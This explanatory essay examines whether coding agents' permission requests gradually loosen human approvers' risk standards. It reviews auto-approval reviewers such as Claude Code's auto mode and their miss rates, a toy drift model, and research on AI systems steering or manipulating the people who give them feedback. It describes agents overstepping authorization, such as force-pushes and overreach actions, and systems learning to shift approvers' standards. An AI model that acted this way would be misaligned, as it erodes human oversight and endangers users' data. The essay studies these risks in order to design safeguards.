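Accuracy here means agreement with the user's choice, which may have been a bad one. In the same study, 90% of participants shared unnecessary data in at least 15.4% of requests. When they wrongly believed that the assistant needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. A predictor that reproduced those mistakes would count as accurate. Similarly, if a developer approves a destructive migration because its name looks harmless, a system that correctly predicts the approval would still let the migration delete the orders.

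High accuracy would not reveal a change in people's risk standards either. The predictor learned from answers given in the same session as the ones it had to predict, and the whole study took about 18 minutes. It could therefore be equally accurate whether people were applying a long-held standard or one they had just formed. Over several months, a predictor that adapted to a user's changing answers would look more accurate than one that still reflected the user's old standard.

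People's answers also depended on what the assistant asked for. When it asked only for necessary data, 68% of participants chose "never share" at least once, compared with about 79% when it also asked for data it didn't need. Some of them were refusing the unnecessary items, but Wu and colleagues suggest that the assistant's mistakes also made users more cautious. A person's past approvals for a careful agent may therefore overstate what they would allow a careless one to do.

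### Criteria from written rules

In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI model reviews actions by following written instructions rather than criteria learned from the user's past approvals. According to Anthropic, these instructions include more than twenty rules about what to block, a few exceptions and a description of which systems to trust, all of which users can edit. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. Reassuring descriptions in those explanations might influence a human approver.

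A fast filter checks each action first, and a slower review with step-by-step reasoning examines whatever the filter flags. Anthropic measured both stages:

| Type of error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 ordinary ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

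An overeager action is an attempt by the agent to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. Under the signal detection model, the first two rows imply that adding the second stage raises sensitivity from about 2.9 to 3.6 and the cut-off from about 1.4 to 2.7. The system therefore misses more harmful actions, even though it is better at distinguishing them from harmless ones.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later, so they don't include actions that nobody noticed.

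In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. When one user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), the reviewer took this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. It could also read too much into an earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic calls this "approval-shaped evidence" and says that rewording the instructions to fix the problem has done more harm than good. Under the written rules, consent covers only what the user authorised, but the reviewer still has to work out what that was.

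Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that it had shown to human testers, far more than the testers did, and that auto mode's performance didn't decline in longer sessions. In a separate set of synthetic attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and it wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checks every action carefully.

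A written rule stays the same even after a user has clicked "approve" 500 times. But people write the rules, and a team that has grown used to production migrations may add an exception for them.

Newer products mostly take a similar approach. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands*, reports that Copilot's assisted permissions became generally available in October. A language model lets clearly safe requests proceed and sends the rest to the user. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, announced a comparable feature for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, in November. Kiro's users had been approving 97.1% of permission requests. The new feature applies the user's rules first, then has a language model review any actions the rules don't cover. In a week of internal use, the model reviewed about 30% of actions and sent about 2% of those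 to the user, or roughly 6 in every 1,000 of all actions.

These products let an approval affect later actions through standing rules. Some of Kiro's prompts, for example, offer "Create allow rule" next to "Allow once". Hedwig's classifier needs several approvals before it stops prompting, but a developer can create a standing rule with one click, and the system treats that click as consent to a whole class of actions.

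### When people know a system is learning

People may answer differently when they know their answers will train an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half supposedly from an AI and half from other people. Some participants knew their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session.

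Participants who were training the AI rejected more of the unfair offers, defined as $3 or less. In a second experiment, with 339 recruits, people did the same even when only others would meet the AI they had trained. They gave up money to teach it to be fair, although not much, because their bonus was a small percentage of one randomly chosen round. In both experiments, people treated offers from an AI about the same as offers from a person.

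The change can outlast the training. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which participants again rejected more unfair offers when they were training an AI. Those who had trained an AI continued to answer differently when they played again, knowing their choices would no longer train anything. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become habitual.

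This is some of the best evidence that working with an AI system can change people's later decisions, but it doesn't show that proposals loosen risk standards. Participants changed because they knew about the training, they became stricter, and their decisions concerned fairness rather than danger. It is uncertain why knowing about the training had this effect. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested this in three more experiments, where people could earn more by teaching an AI to accept unfair offers. Participants still rejected such offers, which suggests that they relied more on intuition than on calculation.

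A developer who knows that Hedwig is learning from their answers could approve more or fewer actions than they otherwise would. They might reject a migration they would normally accept, to teach the system to keep asking about migrations. Or they might approve five harmless-looking edits without much thought because they expect approval to stop the questions. In both cases, the developer is partly answering to shape the system's future behaviour, but the classifier records the answer as a judgement of the proposed action. No known study has compared developers' approvals with and without the knowledge that a system is learning from them.

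## When agent, approver and learned policy adapt to one another

A system that learns from a developer's answers also decides which prompts the developer sees next, and those prompts may change the developer's later answers. The agent may change too, if its maker trains it on which proposals people accept. No known study has measured this loop with real agents and approvers, so the model below is an illustration with invented numbers. It assumes that the approver's cut-off for acceptable risk follows the agent's proposals. The evidence for that assumption comes from studies of dots, ratings and court sentences, not permission prompts.

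### A small model of agent and approver

Suppose every proposal has a perceived risk between 0 and 100. Let m be the average risk of the agent's proposals and T the approver's cut-off. As the approver gets used to the agent, T moves in each round a fraction a of the way towards a point k above the average proposal. The agent learns how far it can go, so m moves a fraction b of the way towards a point s below the cut-off:

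new T = T + a(m + k − T)

new m = m + b(T − s − m)

The margin k is how far above a typical proposal the approver is willing to go, and s is the distance the agent keeps from the cut-off to avoid refusals. Writing g for the gap T − m and subtracting the second equation from the first gives

new g = g + a(k − g) − b(g − s)

The gap stops changing when a(k − g) equals b(g − s), which happens at g = (ak + bs)/(a + b). T and m still move at that gap, both by a(k − g) = ab(k − s)/(a + b) in every round.

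With a = 0.1, b = 0.2, k = 10 and s = 4, the gap settles at 6 points while the cut-off and the average risk both rise by 0.4 points a round, or 20 points in 50 rounds. If individual proposals vary around their average with a standard deviation of 4 points, the approver accepts Φ(6/4), or 93%, of them in both the first round and the fiftieth.

Other assumptions give different results. Each case below starts with an average risk of 30 and a cut-off of 36, and runs for 50 rounds:

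| Case | Average risk | Cut-off | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 36 | 93% |
| Both adapt | 50 | 56 | 93% |
| Only the approver adapts | 30 | 40 | 99% |
| Only the agent adapts | 32 | 36 | 84% |
| Both adapt, with k = 4 and s = 10 | 9 | 17 | 98% |
| Both adapt, but something pulls the cut-off back | 41 | 46 | 87% |

Risk rises most in the only case where the approval rate stays the same. If only one side adapts, it moves a few points and stops, because the other side is fixed. If k is smaller than s, the drift reverses. The agent then stays so far below the cut-off that the approver gets used to mild proposals and becomes stricter, which makes the agent even more cautious.

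In the last row, the approver also feels a pull towards the original cut-off, perhaps from a written policy or the memory of an accident. This pull has strength c and adds c × (original cut-off − T) to each round's change in T. The cut-off stops rising when the pull offsets the upward push, at a(k − s)/c points above where it started. With c = 0.05, the limit is 12 points, and the cut-off rises almost 10 points in the first 50 rounds. With c = 0.01, the limit would be 60 points.

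As the cut-off levels off, the agent catches up, the gap shrinks to 4 points and the approval rate falls towards 84%. A rise in refusals may therefore mean that the approver's cut-off is settling, even though the agent might seem to be getting worse.

The upward drift depends on the approver comparing proposals with one another. An approver who instead learned how many proposals were harmful should become stricter as the agent grew bolder. The model also leaves out accidents, which would probably interrupt the drift long before the average risk rose by 20 points.

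### When the learned policy stops asking

When a learned oversight policy runs the less risky half of the agent's actions without asking, the approver sees only the riskier half, whose average risk is about 3.2 points higher. If the cut-off follows the proposals the approver sees, this has the same effect as adding 3.2 to k, and the drift speeds up from 0.4 to about 0.6 points a round. The approver answers half as many prompts and still accepts about 92% of them. An approver who read the summaries of what had run automatically might keep the milder actions in mind, and then the drift would not speed up.

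When Hedwig runs an action without asking, the policy also gets no evidence of whether the approver would have accepted it. As the approver becomes more tolerant of some kind of action, the policy has Hedwig ask about it less often, so fewer decisions are recorded for the actions on which the approver's standard has changed. Suppose the developer of the online shop loses a table and becomes wary of database changes again. If those changes now run automatically, the policy has no refusals to learn from unless the developer steps in.

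Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for data in which a decision determines which outcomes are observed. A bank, for example, finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. With agents, nobody learns the outcome of an action that the developer refuses, or what the developer would have decided about an action that the policy allows without asking them.

The second gap can be very large. Suppose an agent takes or proposes 1,000 actions, the policy runs 600 of them automatically, and the developer approves 372 of the other 400. The developer might have approved all of the 600 or none of them, so their approval rate for the full set could be between 37% and 97%. Showing that they would have refused at most a tenth of the automatic actions would narrow the range to between 91% and 97%, but that would require evidence from outside the approval log.

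Retraining the policy on the remaining answers can make matters worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a model retrained only on the cases it accepts can end up as different as its settings allow from one trained on every case. In their example, put in terms of loans, every applicant would repay, but the model rejects the 90% who share a certain feature. Its new training data include repayments only from the other 10%, and retraining makes it treat the feature as a bad sign as strongly as its settings allow. The applicants don't react to the model, so the missing labels alone cause the error.

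To handle missing labels, Valdrighi and colleagues set an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each one and train the model against the worst case within those limits. The resulting model stays within a bounded distance of the one that full information would produce, and the two performed about equally well in a lending simulation. Older labels can narrow the limits if changing the model has only a limited effect on people's outcomes. For approvals, that would mean assuming in advance that the approver's standard can't have moved very far.

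The approver may also know things that the log doesn't contain, such as that a colleague made a backup this morning. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines the same problem for judges, who see information that is missing from the court's data, and in that case it obtains only a range of possible answers.

Having several approvers can help recover missing information. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that one loan officer might approve an applicant whom another rejects. If cases reach the officers more or less at random, comparing the officers recovers some of that information. A team could compare its developers in the same way, but the comparison wouldn't show a change if one agent had loosened all their standards equally.

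### A safer agent or a more lenient approver

As the first section explained, even a complete record of approvals wouldn't show whether the agent had proposed safer actions or the approver had accepted more risk. In the model, the approval rate rises from 93% to 98% whether the agent's average risk falls by 2 points or the approver's cut-off rises by 2. Telling these apart requires information about the proposals' risk from another source.

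Outcomes can also be misleading. Suppose that in January half of the actions a developer approves have a 1% chance of causing harm and half have a 4% chance, so that 2.5% of approved actions cause harm on average. By June, 90% of the approved actions have a 1% chance, and the rest have an 8% chance. The average has fallen to 1.7%, although the developer now approves some actions twice as risky as any they approved in January.

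Researchers who study discrimination call this the problem of infra-marginality. If police find weapons less often when they search one group than when they search another, they may be searching the first group on weaker evidence, or the two groups may have different distributions of risk. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, developed a threshold test that estimates the cut-offs for searching and the risk distributions together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that comparing success rates alone could give misleading results in practice.

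The threshold test uses how often officers search and how often they find something. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) explains that it doesn't require knowing what led an officer to each decision. An analyst could treat a developer's early and late approvals as two groups to compare. But a search produces an immediate result, while damage from a bad command may go unnoticed for weeks. A single developer may also see only a handful of harmful actions, too few to estimate two distributions of risk.

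### What repeated retraining settles on

A policy that predicts approvals and then changes them is an example of performative prediction, in which a prediction influences what it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) show when repeated retraining converges. They call a model stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use gives the same model. They call it optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is measured on the data that results from its own use.

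One of their examples is a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the forecast. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the chance would be 70% if forecasts had no effect, but each percentage point of forecast above 50% adds 0.2 points. A forecast of 70% makes the true chance 74%. Retraining on the new flips gives a forecast of 74%, which makes the true chance 74.8%, and so on until both reach 75%. Further retraining leaves the forecast there, and it looks perfectly calibrated.

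The optimal forecast is about 83%, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. Overstating the chance of heads makes the coin less random, and the gain in predictability outweighs the error in the forecast. A 2023 review by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguishes learning, in which a model fits the world better, from steering, in which it changes the world to match its predictions. A learned oversight policy could likewise become more accurate by making an approver more predictable, for example by encouraging them to approve everything.

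Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a single stable model if εβ/γ is less than 1. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β measures how much a change in the data changes the slope of the error that training minimises, and γ measures how sharply that error curves around its lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the coin example, the distance shrinks to a fifth each time, from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2.

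If people respond too strongly, retraining may never settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is always the opposite of what the model predicts, so each retrained model reverses the previous model's prediction. A developer might approve every migration when asked but object whenever one runs without approval. A policy retrained on those reactions would start automating migrations, stop, and start again.

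The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but an approver's decisions also depend on the proposals they have seen before. If a company restored January's policy in June, the approver would not return to January's standards. In the small model above, the gap between the cut-off and the average risk settles, but both keep rising. A policy that judged each action relative to the agent's usual ones could therefore remain accurate, and seem stable, while the risk rose by 20 points.

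Later results suggest that convergence is easier to achieve but less reassuring than it first appeared. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) finds that a learning method converges to stability if the average gap between its performance and that of the best fixed model in hindsight shrinks to zero over time. Many ordinary methods meet that condition. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case where retraining settles on the model with the highest possible error on the data it produces.

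The behaviour of agents trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards, may never stabilise. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies what happens when developers repeatedly fit a model of people's preferences, train an AI on it and collect new data. A small change in the preference model can greatly change the AI's behaviour, so the convergence theorem generally doesn't apply. The behaviour of an agent trained on approvals might change just as much after a small change in what people accept.

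*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contains the published model most similar to the small model. In its equations, a person's values follow a changing environment, while a personal AI assistant keeps a running average of those values and pulls the person back towards it. The distance between the person's values and the assistant's average settles at v/λ, where v is how fast the environment changes and λ is how fast the assistant learns. This distance doesn't depend on how strongly the assistant influences the person.

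That influence affects how far the person lags behind the environment. With the paper's default settings, its formulas for a single user give a lag of 0.08 units, compared with 0.04 if the assistant had no influence. The distance between person and assistant is 0.02 in both cases. Tomašev and colleagues call it a "trust trap" when people keep relying on an assistant because it agrees with them, while both have lost touch with their circumstances.

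Their assistant holds people back, whereas the agent in the small model draws the approver forward. A learned oversight policy could do either, by helping to loosen a standard or by continuing to treat database changes as routine after the developer has good reason to be more careful. Either way, close agreement between policy and approver would be poor evidence that the standard was sound. Tomašev and colleagues tested their equations only in simulations, so the size of these effects in people is unknown.

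### Drift without intent and drift that pays

The agent in the small model tries only to avoid refusals and gets no reward for changing the approver. The cut-off drifts up because the agent and the approver keep adjusting to each other. If the agent keeps a margin s of 1 point instead of 4, the cut-off rises by 0.6 points a round instead of 0.4, but the approval rate falls from 93% to 84%. An agent rewarded only for this round's approvals has no reason to accept the extra refusals, but an agent rewarded over many rounds for completing tasks that need risky actions might have one, because the approver will later accept actions they would now refuse.

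*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how a system can come to pursue such a gain when its designers meant it to consider only the present. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. A system has an incentive to cause this shift if doing so would improve its score, but the incentive can stay hidden if the training method never lets the system learn from the later benefits.

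In one of their tests, Krueger and colleagues had a program choose in each round between cooperating and defecting. Defecting raised its score by half a point in that round but lowered it by a full point in the next. Programs trained to maximize only the current round's score were supposed to defect, and with ordinary training they did. The researchers then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. These populations often learned to cooperate, because programs that had cooperated in earlier rounds scored better and were less likely to be replaced. Q-learning, another common training method, led to persistent cooperation in three of five runs without any such selection.

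A company could make a similar selection by accident if it tried several versions of a coding agent, each with its own group of users for a month, and kept the version with the most approvals. That version may be the one that writes the safest commands, but it may instead be the one whose users became most lenient, even if the company never rewarded any version for influencing people.

Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the programs between copies of the environment so that none would benefit from its own earlier investments. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests but didn't work in a simulated news service. There, selection among copies made the recommender more accurate and changed readers' interests faster and further. The simulation assumed that seeing a topic increased interest in it, so it shows how selection can speed up such a change but doesn't show that real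 readers respond this way.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how much the choice of standard affects a system's score. They simulated users whose preferences changed with what a recommender showed them, then scored the same recommendations by three sets of preferences. The "natural" preferences were those that users would have developed if they had seen random content:

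| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained for long-term engagement and the other two scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the recommender trained for long-term engagement did best when judged by the preferences users ended up with and worst when judged by the ones they started with. An approval rate is like the first measure, because it judges an agent by the standard its approvers hold now. But the researchers designed the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from influencing users, and they note that not all real settings have that property.

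Training for shorter-term rewards is only a partial solution. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would love them if an AI system showed him some. By Bob's own rating, the system loses 100 points for the first one and earns 100 for each later one. Converting Bob therefore breaks even over two steps, so only a system that plans three or more steps ahead gains from it.

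They prove a more general version of this for a simple setting with two possible sets of preferences and no way back to the first. If the changed person would give higher ratings in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by changing them. But a system that plans only a short way ahead can also benefit from some kinds of influence. Clickbait gets clicks before it loses readers' trust, so only a system that plans far enough ahead to account for that loss has a reason to avoid it.

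*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that language models trained on simulated users' feedback sometimes learned to steer users away from actions that would lead to negative feedback. An agent trained on approvals could similarly learn to discourage the checks that lead to refusals, though no known study has tested this with permission prompts.

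### Which standard should count

Suppose a developer's risk cut-off really has risen from 36 in January to 56 in June, and the agent now proposes a migration with a risk of 45. The developer accepts it but would have refused it in January. A learned policy has to treat one of these answers as the better guide, and researchers disagree about how to choose.

The choice is hard only if the developer's risk standard has changed, not just their trust or attention. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 framework combines beliefs, emotions and preferences in a single "cognitive state", so it doesn't separate these cases. A policy for approvals would have to separate them before the dispute could arise.

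The case for judging by the initial standard, here the January cut-off, is that the agent had no part in forming it. Carroll and colleagues argue that judging by an initial standard can still give a system a reason to change someone, because it may have to do so to achieve what they first wanted. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that acted on his original wish would push him into that life and keep him there.

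The initial standard may also have been poor. If a developer sets a first cut-off while new to agents, a policy that kept to it would not reflect anything they learned afterwards. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change people in ways they can't foresee, so holding people to their present values may keep them from such changes.

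Using the approver's current standard respects the person who has to live with the decision now, and it lets people change their minds without having to justify it to a machine. But it also rewards an agent for every change in that standard that makes approval easier. Retraining doesn't protect against this, because an influenced approver will sincerely confirm the new standard each time they are asked.

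The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed that people whose values change use a weighted average of their past, present and expected future values. With equal weights on the January and June cut-offs, the average would be 46, just high enough for the policy to accept the migration. An agent that raised the current cut-off by 2 points would still raise the average by 1 point, so averaging weakens the incentive to influence the approver but doesn't remove it.

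Another possibility is the standard the developer would endorse after careful thought, with accurate figures and no deadline. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems should influence preferences only in ways that people endorse on reflection. They describe layers of preference, from immediate wants to goals, commitments and lasting values. On that view, the developer may approve a proposal at five o'clock mainly to finish work, while remaining just as committed to protecting customers' orders.

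Nobody can observe a considered standard directly, so someone has to decide how much reflection is enough and which information to provide. Those choices can also influence which standard the approver arrives at. Carroll and colleagues make a similar objection to any method that treats one version of a person's preferences as the correct one.

They compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. The most cautious objective allows the system to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all. In their examples, this often means the system should do nothing.

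The same principle may be less restrictive for permissions, because the policy can refer an action to the developer instead of doing nothing. An action with a risk of 30 falls below both the January and June cut-offs, so the policy could allow it automatically. The migration at 45 falls between them, so the policy would refer it to the developer. The developer might well approve it by the looser standard, but a person would have made the decision, and the log would include it. The policy would need a record of the January standard, which it can't recover from approvals alone.

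Most of this debate concerns people's preferences about their own lives. A developer who approves a migration is also taking risks for an employer, and for customers who may lose their orders. If the shop's owner has set a limit of 40, the developer's new willingness to accept more risk doesn't justify a higher limit in the policy. But the owner may have chosen that limit after reading months of approval reports that showed no problems, so the agent's proposals may have changed the owner's standards too.

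## Detecting a moved standard and holding one steady

The shop's owner can't tell from the approval log whether the developer accepts more risk in June than in January. To measure a shift, the owner needs proposals whose risk stays the same, or judges whom the agent hasn't influenced.

### Why approval rates and review times are not enough

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays level, or that don't get longer as the agent's actions grow more complex. Either could mean that the reviewer's attention has lapsed. But review time is an unreliable measure of attention, because a developer who has seen 200 test runs can recognise the next one at a glance, and a long review may include time away from the screen.

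Even together, the two measures don't show whether the risk standard has moved. In the GitHub data, approvals and the time before each review both rose, and Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers rightly trusted agents more, a growing backlog pushed them towards approval, or they had stopped inspecting closely. A looser risk standard is also possible, and it might not affect review time, since a developer can study a migration for ten minutes and then accept a danger they would once have refused.

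### Probe items

A probe item is a test proposal of known risk that the same approver sees at different times. For the developer, it might be a migration that merges two customer tables. If the developer refuses it in January and approves an equivalent one in June, safer proposals can't explain the change. The system has to intercept the probe after the developer answers, so that an approved probe does no damage.

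The developer may still have approved it out of trust in the agent. To rule this out, some probes can come from an unfamiliar agent and include the odds, such as that the migration lost data in 8 of 100 trial runs on a copy. The highest chance of harm that the developer accepts across a series of these probes can also be used to estimate the cost ratio K.

People who remember their January answer may repeat it to seem consistent, so the June probe should be a matched version with different table names. Its risk should be estimated from trial runs, because opinions about risk vary too much. In Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), three simulated reviewers labeled 125 actions by coding agents. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe.

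### Separating sensitivity, cut-off and lapses

A set of probes needs harmless items as well as harmful ones. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the four possible outcomes of a screening decision, since a bag can be harmless or dangerous and the screener can clear it or stop it. With approvals, two rates are enough. If A₀ is the share of harmless probes that the developer approves, A₁ the share of harmful ones, and z the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ, then

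cut-off = z(A₀)

sensitivity = z(A₀) − z(A₁)

Here are the results for two of the cases from the first section:

| | Harmless approved | Harmful approved | Cut-off | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 84% | 16% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| June, after the cut-off has moved | 93% | 31% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| June, with about half of prompts unread | 92% | 57% | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The last row is misleading, as the first section explained. Obviously destructive probes, such as a command to delete every customer order, can help estimate how many prompts the developer approves without reading. If the developer approves 49% of these probes, they are probably leaving about 49% of all prompts unread. If f is that share and A is either approval rate, the approval rate among the prompts they read is (A − f)/(1 − f), which brings the last row back to 84% and 16%. The correction assumes that the developer skips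 prompts at random and understands the destructive ones.

Measuring a change in one person's cut-off takes many probes. With 100 harmless probes in each period, the margin of error on the change is about 0.4, nearly as large as the 0.5 shift in the table. If probes made up 3% of all prompts, it would take more than 3,300 prompts to include 100 of them.

### Fresh reviewers and old decisions

If the owner has no probes, they can ask people who have never worked with the agent to judge its old proposals. These reviewers see a shuffled mix from January and June, without dates or the developer's answers. Suppose the developer approved 81% of the January proposals and 90% of the June ones, while the reviewers approve 80% and 82%. Better proposals would then explain about 2 of the 9 points, and a change in the developer would explain the other 7.

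That change could still reflect justified trust, because the fresh reviewers don't know the agent's record. They may also lack information that the developer had, such as that morning's backup. And once they have judged hundreds of the agent's proposals, they are no longer fresh.

### Planted tests at airports

Airports have used something like probe items for years. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A security officer, or screener, who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the image was a test.

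*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners took over four years at a European airport. Each screener had to see about 100 images for the data to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, require at least 0.8.

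The scores also predicted how screeners did when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners caught planted items more often than real ones, so a 90% score doesn't mean a screener would find 90% of real threats.

Scores rose over the four years, either because screeners became more skilled or because they began to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two causes. Familiar probes could create a similar problem with approvals, because a developer who learned to spot them might refuse them all while accepting more risk from real proposals.

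Probes may not need to look perfect. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners and found that items lying at an unnatural angle were easier to detect. About one image in six had this flaw. They estimated that removing it would raise the share of missed images only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

Planted tests also make threats appear more often, which should counter the low-prevalence effect. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, this effect occurs partly because people look at fewer objects when targets are rare. Neither airport study compared screeners with and without planted images, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

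This effect is a drawback for measurement because probes can change the cut-off they are supposed to measure. Suppose 1% of an agent's proposals are harmful and the owner adds three harmful probes per 100. If the developer can't tell the probes from real proposals, the harmful share rises to almost 4%. For an approver with a K of 19 and a sensitivity of 2, the best cut-off then falls from 1.83 to about 1.13. Comparisons over time are fair only if the rate of probes stays constant.

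### An experiment that could answer the question

No known study has combined these measures to test whether agents' proposals change risk standards. A suitable experiment would have developers build features for a practice shop over two weeks, with an agent that asks for permission. The developers would earn a bonus for finished work and lose part of it whenever an action they approved damaged data. These payments would stay the same throughout, so the developers would have no financial reason to accept more risk later.

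The researchers would randomly assign each developer to one of four streams of proposals:

- **Stable:** 5% of proposals are harmful throughout.
- **Safer:** the share falls steadily from 5% to 1%.
- **Gradually riskier:** the share rises steadily from 5% to 20%.
- **Abruptly riskier:** the share jumps from 5% to 20% halfway through.

Both riskier streams contain the same number of harmful proposals overall. Half of the developers in each group would learn the outcome of every proposal, including what would have happened if they had approved the ones they refused. Lyu and colleagues found that after feedback stopped, people partly kept the cut-off they had learned with it, so each developer should stay in the same feedback condition throughout.

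Everyone would answer the same set of probes before, during and after the two weeks, and again six weeks later. After a riskier stream, the explanations predict different answers:

| Explanation | Borderline probes from the familiar agent | Probes with stated odds from an unfamiliar agent | Obviously destructive probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the proposals changed | No change | No change | Refused |
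| Accurate beliefs about the agent | Fewer approvals | No change | Refused |
| Lapsed attention | More approvals | More approvals | Many approved |
| Actions look less dangerous | More approvals | No change | Refused |
| Looser risk standard | More approvals | More approvals | Refused |

The stable stream provides a check on attention: if repetition makes developers less attentive, their attention should lapse there too. The safer stream helps to separate trust from contrast, because developers who have good reason to trust the agent should approve more of its borderline probes, while those who compare each proposal with the others should approve fewer.

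If feedback corrects people's beliefs about the agent, any loosening in the riskier streams should be weaker among those who receive feedback. If small steps matter, as accounts of normalised deviance suggest, standards should loosen more in the gradual stream than in the abrupt one. During the six-week break, attention should largely recover and contrast with the agent's other proposals should fade. The clearest evidence for the claim would therefore be that developers in the riskier streams still accepted higher stated odds after the break than before the experiment, and that this increase was larger than any in the stable group.

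If individual changes in the cut-off had a standard deviation of 0.6, the study would need about 90 people in each of the eight combinations of stream and feedback, or 720 in total, to detect a difference of 0.25 between two of them. The developers might also take more risks than they would at work, because no real customer could lose an order.

### Rules written in advance

A team can try to keep its standards steady without waiting for that experiment. Reminders alone are unlikely to work, since warnings, instructions and small prizes did not stop judgements from shifting in the colour experiments. The team could instead decide what to allow before an agent proposes anything.

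In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026), Yan tested this in the simulated day described earlier with 113 participants, none of whom worked in software. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had requested. Examples include reading the user's bank transactions and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

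One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model let 8 harmless actions through and sent the other 10 to the user. The third group wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approval of every action | Model review | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
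| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

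The rules were weak mainly because most of them left the decision to a person when the agent asked. Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask" and only 16 to "never". Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133 when prompted. The "never" rules blocked all 31 overreach actions they covered.

It is unclear why people with rules approved so much. Those who chose "never" saw no prompts for that category, which left more lenient people to answer, but this can't explain the whole gap. Even if every automatic block is counted as a refusal, 60% of the overreach in the rules group went ahead, compared with 40% among people who approved each action. The rules may have made people feel protected. Yan also recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar among the original recruits.

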